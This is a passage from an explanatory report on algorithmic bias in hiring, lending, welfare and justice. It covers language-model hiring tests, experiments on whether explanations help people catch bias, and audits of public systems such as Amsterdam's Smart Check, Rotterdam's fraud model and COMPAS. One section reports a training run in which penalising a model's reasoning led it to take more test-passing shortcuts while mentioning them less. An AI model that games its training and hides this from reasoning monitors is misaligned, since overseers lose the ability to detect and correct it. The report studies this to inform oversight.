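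*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison. The researchers wrote resumes without names for 100 jobs in Singapore, then varied only the languages, hobbies, activities and voluntary work to suggest a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. One resume might list Mandarin and a robotics club, and another Malay and volunteering at a mosque. Eighteen models judged the resumes in two tests, one comparing each resume with a version without these details and the other giving it a score. The researchers ran both tests with and without asking the models for two or three sentences of reasons before the verdict.

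The models generally favoured resumes that suggested Chinese and Caucasian candidates over those that suggested Malay and Indian ones. Results from American tests, in which recent models mostly favour minorities, may therefore not apply elsewhere. Developers may have concentrated on the groups that American studies measure.

Asking models for reasons did not reduce bias on average. In the direct comparisons, the gap in success rates between the best-treated and worst-treated groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 percentage points. In the scoring test, the gap in how often each group reached the top score rose from 6.3 to 7.2 points. Some models improved and others got worse, with no statistically significant tendency in either direction. According to the abstract, asking for explanations "may amplify bias", but the results support only the weaker conclusion that it does not reliably reduce bias.

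### Penalising what a model writes

A developer who finds a model writing about applicants' race might train it to stop, but an experiment on a different problem suggests this could go wrong. In training, models sometimes earn a high score by taking a shortcut, such as writing code that passes a test without doing the job. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also acted on the model's written reasoning.

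Cheng (2026) quotes the main results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer acted on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

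Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the problem had more than halved when it had grown. The reasoning was still of some use at the end, since the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, but it had become a worse guide to them, and this decline was hard to notice from the reasoning alone.

The run concerned shortcuts, not social bias, and no study discussed here has repeated it with race or gender. The same thing could plausibly happen there, because training that penalizes mentions of race can remove the mentions without changing the decisions. Ramineni and colleagues argue that training on human ratings already works somewhat like this, because it mainly teaches models to avoid openly biased language.

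A regulator or buyer that rejected models for mentioning ethnicity in their reasons would reject Grok before GPT-4.1, even though GPT-4.1 favoured Black candidates in the hiring test without this showing in its stated reasons. It would do better to penalise differences in decisions between ethnic groups, which a developer can't remove by rewording the reasons.

### What stated reasons are still good for

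An auditor learns more when a model's stated reasons mention a protected attribute than when they don't. If the city's model generates an explanation that a claimant's mosque makes her account less credible, the office has a reason to stop using that output and test the model at once. The mention doesn't prove that the mosque affected the score, because models can cite factors that had little influence. The office can check by removing mentions of the mosque from this letter, and from a few hundred others, and scoring them again. It still has to run this test even if the model's explanations never mention mosques.

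A model's stated reasons can also suggest what to test. An auditor who reads a few hundred of them may notice that the model often comments on the tone of letters or on gaps in employment, which she had not planned to test. She can then rewrite the letters to vary these factors and count how many decisions change. Arcuschin and colleagues' method proposes factors from the applications alone, so factors drawn from the reasons would complement it.

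Comparing reasons across similar files can reveal inconsistency even if nobody knows the cause. In the loan example, neither the approval nor the rejection looked suspicious by itself, but together they showed that the model had applied two standards to the same debts. The applicant saw only one answer, so the lender, a regulator or someone else who can see many files has to make this comparison.

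Stated reasons are most useful to the claimant when she disputes the result. If the model writes that her March payslip is missing and she has it, she can prove the statement wrong, whatever produced her score. An official can also check the statement against the file. The reasons are a less reliable guide to what she should do next time. She might send every payslip with her next claim and still face an investigation, because the score also depended on something the stated reasons left out.

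## Whether explanations help people notice and correct bias

Many institutions let a model recommend and an official decide. The official, unlike the claimant, can overrule the model, and institutions expect explanations to help officials catch biased recommendations. Researchers have tested this expectation by giving people biased models and recording what they notice and decide.

### Noticing bias and deciding fairly

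These experiments measure whether people think a model is unfair, whether they are right, and whether their own decisions become fairer. Suppose the city's model recommends investigating six of ten claims from group A and four of ten from group B, although both sets contain the same number of errors.

Clara sees in the explanation that the model uses country of birth, and she correctly calls it unfair. But the other reasons look sound to her, so she approves every recommendation, and her decisions are unfair too. David notices no bias and wrongly calls the model fair. He happens to find two of the flags in group A weak and drops them, so he investigates four claims from each group, and his decisions are fair. Eva reviews a different model, which treats the groups equally by every measure the city uses. She sees ethnicity in the list of inputs and wrongly calls the model unfair.

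Most earlier research on explanations and fairness measured perceptions, according to Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, although only the decisions affect claimants.

### Loans, gender and women's colleges

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, examined whether explanations help people notice bias and correct it. They recruited 369 people in the United States online and analysed the answers of the 350 who passed attention checks. Participants read profiles of people who had applied for small loans, saw a model's prediction of whether each applicant would repay on time, and then made their own.

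The loans were real, but the records did not include gender, so the researchers invented it, making 60% of men and 40% of women repay on time. One model used the applicant's gender. Another used the applicant's university, which was a proxy for gender because some were women's colleges. In every set of ten profiles, the model accepted three of five men and two of five women. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives a ratio of 0.67, where 1 means equal treatment. US guidelines on hiring treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a harmful effect on a group.

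Of the participants, 206 saw a bar chart of how much each feature had pushed the prediction up or down, and the other 144 saw only the prediction. After ten profiles, the researchers told everyone that the model had failed the 0.8 standard. They also told some participants whose profiles listed universities which of those universities were associated with women. Everyone then judged ten more profiles.

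The table shows how each change affected participants' agreement that the model was fair (on a scale from 1 to 5) and the ratio in their own decisions. Effects marked "n.s." were not statistically significant.

| Change | Model used gender: fairness rating | Model used gender: ratio | Model used university: fairness rating | Model used university: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explanations | −0.89 | −0.13 | +0.11 (n.s.) | −0.10 |
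| Disclosing the bias to people with explanations | −0.01 (n.s.) | +0.09 (n.s.) | −0.43 | +0.10 |
| Disclosing the bias and the link to gender to people without explanations | – | – | −0.42 | +0.06 (n.s.) |
| Disclosing the bias and the link to gender to people with explanations | – | – | −0.66 | +0.16 |
| Explanations and the fullest disclosure, compared with neither | −1.01 | +0.01 (n.s.) | −0.46 | +0.03 (n.s.) |

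Explanations helped people see the bias when the chart contained a bar for gender, but not when it contained a bar for university. In both cases, the explanations made people's decisions less fair. They lowered the acceptance rate for women by 13 percentage points when the model used gender and by 7 points when it used university, but did not significantly change the rate for men.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts helped people rationalise the model's predictions, and participants' written comments support this. Before the disclosure, one participant wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". Another recognised Bryn Mawr as a women's college but didn't know how to tell from the chart whether the prediction was biased. Even after the disclosure, one participant reasoned that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

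Telling people about the bias helped most when the bias was indirect and they also had explanations. In that case, participants who learned which colleges were linked to women accepted 10 percentage points more women. Without the explanatory charts, the same information made people think worse of the model but did not clearly change their decisions, perhaps because they could not see which predictions the college had affected.

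People given both explanations and disclosure decided about as fairly as people given neither (last row of the table), so the disclosure mainly undid the harm done by the explanations. This limits the case for combining them. On average, participants made fairer decisions than the model alone, whatever they were shown.

Because everyone received a disclosure between the two sets of profiles, part of the improvement could have come from practice or from the fairness questions participants had just answered, rather than from the disclosure. Participants without explanations went through the same steps and changed less, which is evidence against that possibility, but their decisions were fairer to begin with, so they had less to correct.

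The other difficulty is that women in the invented data did repay less often than men. Following the model therefore made participants slightly more accurate by the study's measure, and the disclosures made those who had seen universities slightly less accurate. The experiment shows whether people moved towards or away from equal acceptance rates, but not whether they would recognise a woman whom the model had wrongly rejected.

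The harm may also continue after people stop seeing the explanations. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on bids for rental housing in which explanations of a biased model made people's decisions less fair, even after the researchers removed the model.

### Overrides that follow the highlighted words

Schoeffer and colleagues examined whether people overrule a model's recommendations when they are wrong. Participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher, earning more for accurate answers. The model recommended an answer for each biography, and its mistakes followed gender stereotypes. It classed too many women as teachers and too many men as professors.

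The researchers trained two models that gave identical recommendations, one relying on gendered words and the other on words related to the job. They used LIME to highlight the words that mattered most to each model. One group of participants saw the highlights for the first model, another saw those for the second, and a third saw no explanation. Because the recommendations were the same, any difference between the groups came from what they were shown as an explanation, if anything.

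Explanations that highlighted words did not make participants more accurate, according to Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary published by the University of Texas. Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule the model when the highlighted words were gendered than when they were job-related, but these overrides were no more accurate. Those who saw gendered words classed more women as professors, whether or not the women were professors. Those who saw job-related words followed the stereotypes and classed more men as professors, including men who were teachers.

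Gaps in error rates between men and women shrank in the first case and grew in the second. A gap can shrink without anyone's judgments becoming more accurate. Suppose, for example, that there are ten professors and ten teachers of each sex, and the model makes the mistakes shown in the second column. A participant who suspects bias changes the prediction for four women from "teacher" to "professor" and is right about two of them.

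| Mistake | Model alone | After the overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Female professors classed as teachers | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Male professors classed as teachers | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Female teachers classed as professors | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Male teachers classed as professors | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Both gaps fall from three people to one, but the total is still ten mistakes. Some people would count this as progress, because the mistakes are spread more evenly between the sexes. It isn't the correction of errors that advocates of explanation usually promise, because two teachers are now wrongly classed as professors.

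The result for job-related words is more worrying for institutions that remove protected attributes from their models. If proxies preserve the old errors, nothing in the explanations will look suspicious. People who trust a model less when they see gendered words, and more when they don't, are making the same assumption as fairness through unawareness, that a model is fair if it doesn't use protected attributes.

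A language model's stated reasons could have the same effect, because they often leave out gender and race. If officials respond to written reasons as these participants responded to highlighted words, a paragraph about payslips and working hours will make officials more likely to accept a biased flag.

### When understanding a model lowers trust in it

In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) found that the better people understood a biased model, the less they trusted it. Companies often hope that explanations will instead increase trust.

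The study's 818 participants, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, looked at seven of a model's loan recommendations. The model recommended loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test set. One of the seven examples showed a man and a woman who received different recommendations even though their features were identical except for gender.

In the first part of the study, 438 people each saw one of six displays from five explanation tools, including SHAP and LIME. People understood the model best with LIME's bar charts and worst with Anchors, which states if-then rules. Ceteris-paribus profiles, which plot how the output would change if one feature changed, did almost as badly as Anchors. The profiles also produced the lowest perception of bias and the highest trust, even though they contain a counterfactual test for sex, which an auditor would want to see. Participants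 had to work out how much sex mattered from the shape of the graph, and many apparently did not.

Across all the displays, greater understanding went with lower trust (a correlation of −0.28). Perceived bias appears to account for nearly all of this relationship. Each additional point of understanding went with 0.27 points more perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 points less trust. Through perceived bias, then, each point of understanding was associated with about 0.63 points less trust. Once the researchers controlled for perceived bias, understanding had no clear effect on trust.

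Kaufman and colleagues ran three further experiments to test for causation, which a correlation cannot establish. The effects below are in standard deviations, where about 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium.

| Change | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explicit values to the ceteris-paribus plots | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
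| Designing the display to make bias less noticeable | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

Lower trust is the right result if the model does not deserve trust. A loan applicant who learns that the model treats women worse has good reason to rely on it less, but a bank that judged explanations by how much trust they created would reject the display that showed her this. A display that lowered trust in every model would also be useless. The second row is the most encouraging because people who saw a fairer model through a clear display trusted it more.

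In the last row, a busier display made people see less bias in the model and trust it more, even though the model was as biased as before and they understood it nearly as well. A company that tests several displays on its customers and keeps the one they trust most could hide bias without intending to.

People's own interests also affected their answers. Participants trusted the model far more when they thought it would give them a loan, or when they agreed that it would be right to refuse them. Some considered even the fairer model discriminatory because its inputs included sex and age, which is Eva's mistake. Because the charts showed sex directly, the study provides little evidence about proxies. Participants also reported how much they trusted the model without making any decisions, so the study does not show whether lower trust would have led to fairer loans.

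### A parole experiment and the effect of chance

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports that warnings about bias make decisions fairer. The researchers asked 48 people in the United States, half of them Black and half white, to grant or deny parole. They took the cases from the COMPAS records but copied each criminal history across Black and white men and women, so that no group was more likely to reoffend.

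Each participant decided 8 cases alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The order varied between participants. The researchers calculated how much each person's accuracy differed between groups, ignoring the direction of the difference. The average gap was largest when people decided alone and smallest when they had the charts.

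However, gaps calculated this way shrink as the number of cases grows, even if nothing else changes. Suppose a participant is right 60% of the time for every group, which is close to the average in all three conditions. With only four Black and four white candidates, she might by luck be right about three from one group and two from the other, a gap of 25 points. The table compares the average gaps that chance alone would produce with the gaps Daish and colleagues measured.

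| Condition | Cases | Gap expected by chance | Measured gap, ethnicity | Measured gap, sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27 points | 27 points | 24 points |
| With AI recommendations | 16 | 19 points | 17 points | 17 points |
| With recommendations and bias charts | 32 | 14 points | 11 points | 11 points |

Chance could explain nearly the whole decline. It would also explain why the gap between men and women shrank as much as the ethnic gap, although the charts included no information about sex. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the different numbers of cases would not distort their results, but the figures above make that hard to accept. Giving everyone the same number of cases in each condition would settle whether the different numbers caused the decline.

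The recommendations and charts were also simulated. The researchers balanced the advice across groups and made the charts from random numbers, so the AI had no actual bias for participants to correct. At most, the experiment could show that reminding people of bias makes them more careful about their own. Participants partly understood the charts, correctly identifying the amount of bias shown 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. The charts also made the system harder to use, lowering its usability score from 73 to 65 out of 100.

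### Explanations that people can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations often fail to improve decisions because they help only when they let people check whether the AI's advice is correct. If an AI reports that a maze has a way out and draws the path, anyone can check the answer by following the path. If it predicts that a defendant will reoffend and lists age and prior arrests as its main reasons, the list describes how the model reached its prediction but gives no way to check whether the prediction is correct.

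One paper lists 29 comparisons from earlier studies, on tasks that include lending, pretrial detention and fraud detection. In 21, people using AI with explanations did not do better than both the AI alone and people alone. In three they did, but they also did so without the explanations. The remaining five were clear successes, all on tasks where people could check the answer, such as mazes and trivia questions.

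The theory is about accuracy, but it also suggests why bias is hard to spot. An official can check a missing payslip against the claimant's file, but she can't tell from one file whether the model flags group A too often, because that pattern only appears across thousands of files. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of one score wouldn't reveal it. She could check the effect of a single word if the screen stated how far the claimant's score would fall with "church" in place of "mosque". The poor results for ceteris-paribus plots suggest that a sentence would work better than a graph.

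Most explanations written by language models are not designed with the reader's decision in mind. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an attempt to design them for people judging whether a text was written by a person or an AI. The researchers collected 4,520 texts, trained a simulator on people's decisions about some of them, and set aside 15% for a randomised experiment on human readers. They kept the verdict out of the explanations because readers can unconsciously move towards a stated verdict. A paragraph that begins by recommending an investigation might have that effect in the welfare office. But the researchers can tell when a reader is wrong because they know who or what wrote each text, whereas it is rarely known whether a welfare flag is biased.

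### Officials with real cases

The people in the loan, biography and parole experiments were not professionals, and their answers did not affect real loans or prison terms, which is typical of this research. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Twenty of the studies used lay people or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. Explanations based on features had no clear effect on how well people told good advice from bad, whereas methods that made people think harder before accepting advice tended to help.

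Professionals might do better than online volunteers because they know the field and are accountable for their decisions, or worse because they are tired and have hundreds of files to review. Volunteers use a model for about an hour, while an official who works with one for years might learn its faults or stop looking for them.

The best evidence about officials comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in a US county where teams of social workers decide which reported families to investigate. For a random subset of the 4,681 cases, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk of a child being placed in foster care, but they were free to ignore it.

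The teams looked at the score in at least 73% of those decisions but did not follow it mechanically. They investigated about as many families as before, yet hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% among these children. Without the score, workers had investigated Black children much more often than others with similar risk factors. With it, they investigated low-scoring Black children at about the same rate as other low-scoring children, and Grimon and Mills found no sign that more of these children came to harm as a result. Black children made up only 4% of the sample, fewer than 200 cases, so this result needs to be replicated.

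The trial tested access to a score, not explanations of it. It shows that a model can reduce the bias of the people who use it, which experiments with deliberately biased models cannot show. Unlike the online volunteers, the workers discussed each case in teams of about five and had information that the model lacked, such as what the caller had just reported. Their notes suggest that the score led them to pay more attention to recent changes in the family. The score improved equity more in larger teams.

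Evidence on judges is thinner. Grimon and Mills mention one earlier trial of an algorithm in court, which evaluated a single judge.

### What human review can catch

If the welfare office wants its officials to catch biased flags, these results suggest giving them facts about the system as a whole, such as which group it flags too often and through which inputs. Such facts at least gave people in the loan experiment a reason to disagree with the model, while a feature chart for each file is likely to increase agreement. The city can only disclose a bias after an outcome audit has found it, and by then correcting the model is usually better than asking every official to compensate. Disclosure makes most sense while a correction is under way, or if the city bought the model and cannot change it.

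Even officials who know that a model is biased may correct for it badly. If they know only that it is too harsh on group A, they have to guess which of its flags to drop, and may drop the justified ones. Goyal and colleagues point out that their participants judged applicants one at a time, which made it hard to pick out the women who most deserved a different decision. Reviewing similar claims from both groups side by side might help.

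The office should also record overrides by group and check a random sample of them. A high override rate proves little, since people in the biography experiment overruled the model more often without doing so more accurately. A low rate could mean the model is good or that nobody is really reviewing its output. Asking officials for their own judgment before they see the score would show how often they change their minds after seeing it, and whether they do so more often for one group.

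Even excellent officials can correct only part of the bias. The city's officials see only the claims that the model has flagged, whereas the social workers in the trial considered every family in the meeting, whatever its score. The officials can drop unfair flags in group A, but no explanation attached to a flag can help them find the faulty claims in group B that the model missed.

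## How bias was found in public systems

The experiments with volunteers used models that the researchers already knew to be biased. When a city or ministry runs a system, somebody has to find out whether it is biased. In most of the seven cases below, people found the bias by comparing results across groups. Explanations of the model mainly helped people work out where the bias came from.

### How Amsterdam designed Smart Check

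In 2019 Amsterdam began designing a system much like the invented city's. Amsterdam's caseworkers screen each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The article comes from a joint investigation by the nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

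The new model, Smart Check, would take over the first screening. The city wanted it to flag fewer people than the caseworkers did, find errors in a larger share of those it flagged and treat groups more fairly. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, an interpretable model of the kind that Rudin recommends. Such a model learns a curve for each feature, and sometimes for pairs of features, and adds up their values to produce a score, so an official can see how much an applicant's assets or previous benefits contributed. Smart Check had 15 features and sent anyone who scored above 0.56 to an investigator. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid obvious proxies such as postcodes.

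The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation. If investigators had been stricter with migrants, the model could learn to be stricter with them too. More than half of the training files had the label, although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A model trained on such files is likely to find problems too often.

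The developers made an early correction to the model after presenting it in late 2021 to the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and advocates. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research website, the council objected to year of birth as an input, among other things, and the developers then removed potentially discriminatory variables. The council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud, so it could object from the list of inputs alone, without the bias analysis that was also presented. The council also thought that the whole project should stop, because the city would be processing everyone's data to find the roughly 3% of applications that were fraudulent, but the city went ahead.

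### The first bias and the reweighting

The city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants. Whether the model looked biased depended on the measure, as these figures from Lighthouse Reports for the original model show:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
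| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last. The figures imply that about 60% of non-Dutch applications and 47% of Dutch ones counted as worth investigating. An imperfect model could not satisfy all four measures with true rates that far apart.

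Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-citizens than Dutch citizens. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The city's model was readable and did not use nationality as an input, but the city still needed the applicants' nationalities to discover the bias. The model's curves could show, for example, that having several past addresses raised a score, but not which group had more addresses.

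The city also tested its caseworkers, which few institutions do before automating a task. The caseworkers had the opposite tendency, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. Suppose the data contain 500 people with a Western nationality and 500 with a non-Western one, and that investigators found problems with 200 of the first group and 300 of the second. If nationality and problems were unrelated, there would be 250 problem cases in each group. The standard method gives each case the weight that produces this balance:

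| | Western nationality | Non-Western nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Problem found | 250/200 = 1.25 | 250/300 = 0.83 |
| No problem found | 250/300 = 0.83 | 250/200 = 1.25 |

The model then learns from data in which both groups have problems equally often. This is the right correction if the original difference came from biased investigators, but if part of the difference was real, the method removes that part too.

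The correction worked by the city's chosen measure. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrongful flags, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the difference between the two groups in how often a flag was wrong grew substantially. Parents with nothing to investigate had also been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, a difference the city had not looked for, and the reweighting substantially increased it.

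Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned of such effects. He argued that a model may treat migrants fairly on average but still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Each further division leaves fewer people in each group, which makes bias harder to detect.

### The live pilot

In 2023 Amsterdam used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. According to the journalists, it was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. The original model had the opposite biases. The reweighted model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at choosing whom to investigate.

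The city's own account is more favourable. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The accounts also disagree about the comparison. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a human reviewed each application alongside the model.

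The two findings on bias are easier to reconcile because the pilot was small enough that chance could have produced the difference between women and men. If it had included 800 women and 800 men, and the model had wrongly flagged 98 of the women and 80 of the men, women would have been 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged. Even if the model treated the sexes alike, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would appear about 15% of the time. The pilot is therefore better evidence that passing the earlier test did not guarantee fairness in use than it is of a lasting bias against women.

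The system probably flagged too many people because, as Lighthouse Reports suggests, the threshold of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants, since problems were much more common in the training data than among them. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and a higher threshold would not necessarily have removed it.

### Why Amsterdam stopped

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot. The project could continue only if the city was certain it could prevent unintended discrimination, and it was not. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, agreed that the city couldn't "definitely" rule out discrimination, but he and others on the team wanted about another year to test and refine the model. The city council backed the alderman in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000,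 plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

Screening went back to the caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objects that this was also a decision to accept bias. He has a point, since the caseworkers could not have met a standard of certainty either. De Zwart's case for stopping is stronger because it doesn't rest on certainty. He argued that the city had not shown that the model was necessary or useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. The pilot's weak results, as the journalists describe them, support him.

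Better testing before launch might have reduced the uncertainty but not removed it. Hilde Weerts, who studies algorithmic fairness at Eindhoven University of Technology, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that people can only really establish discrimination once it has happened. A city that accepts this needs a pilot large enough to detect bias and harmless enough to be worth running. Amsterdam's reinvestigations, which had no consequences for applicants, came closer to this than its live pilot did.

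### Rotterdam's fraud model

Rotterdam used a much less readable model. From 2017 to 2021 it ranked the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their estimated risk of fraud, and officials investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people each year. The model had 315 inputs, including caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It combined 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions in sequence, so an official could follow a single tree but not how all 500 together produced a score.

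The first warning came in 2021, when the city's auditors, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, published *gekleurde technologie*. They warned that the model might produce biased results because it used low literacy, a possible proxy for migrant background, but they did not measure the effect of this input. They also found that people called in for a new investigation could not see clearly what part the algorithm had played in it.

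Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED measured it two years later. After a long series of information requests, Rotterdam gave the journalists its code, a list of the inputs with their importance and finally the model. The city refused to release the training data and sent charts of each variable instead, but it accidentally included the real records, without names, in the file behind the charts.

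The journalists used two tests. They compared the scores of real groups, such as men and women, and then ran a counterfactual test by making two copies of the data, one in which everyone was a man and one in which everyone was a woman. They did the same for other characteristics:

- With poor Dutch throughout, people were 2.2 times as likely to get a high-risk score as with good Dutch.
- Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged.
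- Parents were over-represented among high scorers by a factor of 1.7, but by only 1.09 for people with one child when parenthood alone changed. Other features that go with being a parent, such as past relationships, accounted for much of the difference.
- A profile that combined several traits, a migrant mother, was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man.

Both tests were needed. Women's average score was about 0.01 higher than men's, but changing only a person's gender from male to female raised the score by almost 0.02. Being a woman counted against someone in the model, and other features partly hid this in the averages. Comparing groups alone would have understated the direct bias, and the counterfactual test alone would have missed most of the disadvantage parents faced.

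The list of inputs by importance also helped, because it ranked age far above everything else. The journalists then found that younger people scored higher. The training data had only 52 people under 27, where a representative sample would have had about 880, so the model had learned its most influential pattern from very few young people. The explanation helped the journalists find this fault, though they also needed the data itself. Critics of LIME doubted that such tools could help people find faults in data.

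They could not show how often the model was wrong about each group, because Rotterdam withheld the results of past investigations. Without those results, nobody can tell how much of a gap in scores between groups reflects real differences in errors. The past results were also open to doubt, because many came from anonymous tips or from campaigns aimed at particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood. About half of the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients. The model was only 50% better at finding violations than random selection.

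Rotterdam accepted the main findings and said that its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It had changed the model's inputs four times before suspending the model in 2021, a decision WIRED attributes to the auditors' criticism. The code included a test for the over-representation of groups, but the city confirmed that it had not used the test. The city later cancelled the successor model, according to a press report quoted in a council question published by Gemeente Rotterdam.

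### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The best-known Dutch case involved the tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits. It used a self-learning model to choose which benefit applications officials should check by hand, and one of the model's direct inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and it later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

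Anyone who read the list of inputs could have spotted the problem, but the parents could not see it. They knew only that their benefits had stopped and that the authority wanted years of payments back, sometimes over a missing signature. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that officials who reviewed high-risk applications also did not learn why the model had selected those applications. In the loan experiment by Goyal and colleagues, people readily noticed bias when an explanation named gender, so a simple explanation might have alerted some of these officials.

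Complaints exposed the scandal instead. A lawyer for some of the families contested the decisions, the national ombudsman investigated, and journalists and members of parliament pressed for documents for years. The regulator could then demand access to the system. According to the Pulitzer Center, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned in 2021.

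It is uncertain how much of this the model caused. Lighthouse Reports called the extent of the model's role unclear in its Rotterdam investigation, but *The Limits of Ethical AI*, also by Lighthouse Reports, describes an algorithm as having a "leading role". Amnesty International (2023) takes a position in between, that a discriminatory algorithm contributed to the scandal. The more cautious accounts fit the facts better, because officials demanded full repayment for small mistakes and treated whole groups of parents as suspects, which a model that did not use nationality would not have prevented.

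The tax authority abandoned the model, and the state set up a compensation scheme. The families had first needed someone to look at their files and correct the errors. Vredenburgh's argument for pairing explanations with an effective appeal applies here, because parents who did appeal could lose for years.

### Checks on benefit advances in the United Kingdom

In the UK, new claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine learning model to flag requests that may be fraudulent, and staff then review them.

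In an internal analysis from February 2024, the department compared how often the model wrongly selected people from different groups and found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request, and the Guardian reported it in December 2024.

The department had not tested the model for bias by race, sex or religion. It judged that keeping the model in use was reasonable and proportionate because a member of staff makes the final decision. Staff review offers less protection than this suggests, because by the time staff drop a wrongful flag, the claimant may already have waited longer for money she needed. Staff also see one file at a time, which makes it hard for them to notice a pattern of bias across claimants.

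### COMPAS and its aftermath

The dispute over COMPAS, a US tool for predicting reoffending, began when ProPublica used public records to check the tool's predictions. It obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and checked who faced new charges over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants low risk.

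ProPublica could not have obtained an explanation of the score, because the formula was a trade secret, but it did not need one. Northpointe, the developer, replied that its scores were calibrated, so each side could cite a fairness measure that supported its position.

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed that COMPAS was no more accurate than online volunteers with no training in criminal justice. A formula using only age and number of previous convictions did about as well. Courts could understand this formula more easily, but it had similar gaps between Black and white defendants. In 2019 Matias Barenstein found that ProPublica had followed some reoffenders for longer than other defendants, which raised the apparent reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%. Correcting this hardly changed the gaps in false alarms. He could check this only because ProPublica had published its data.

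Northpointe, since renamed Equivant, rejected the criticism and continued to sell the tool. The case prompted much of the research on competing measures of fairness, but it had less effect on the courts.

### Predicting cost in place of need

In the next two cases, the model predicted its target reasonably well, but the bias came from the target. An audit that does not examine the target can miss this kind of bias.

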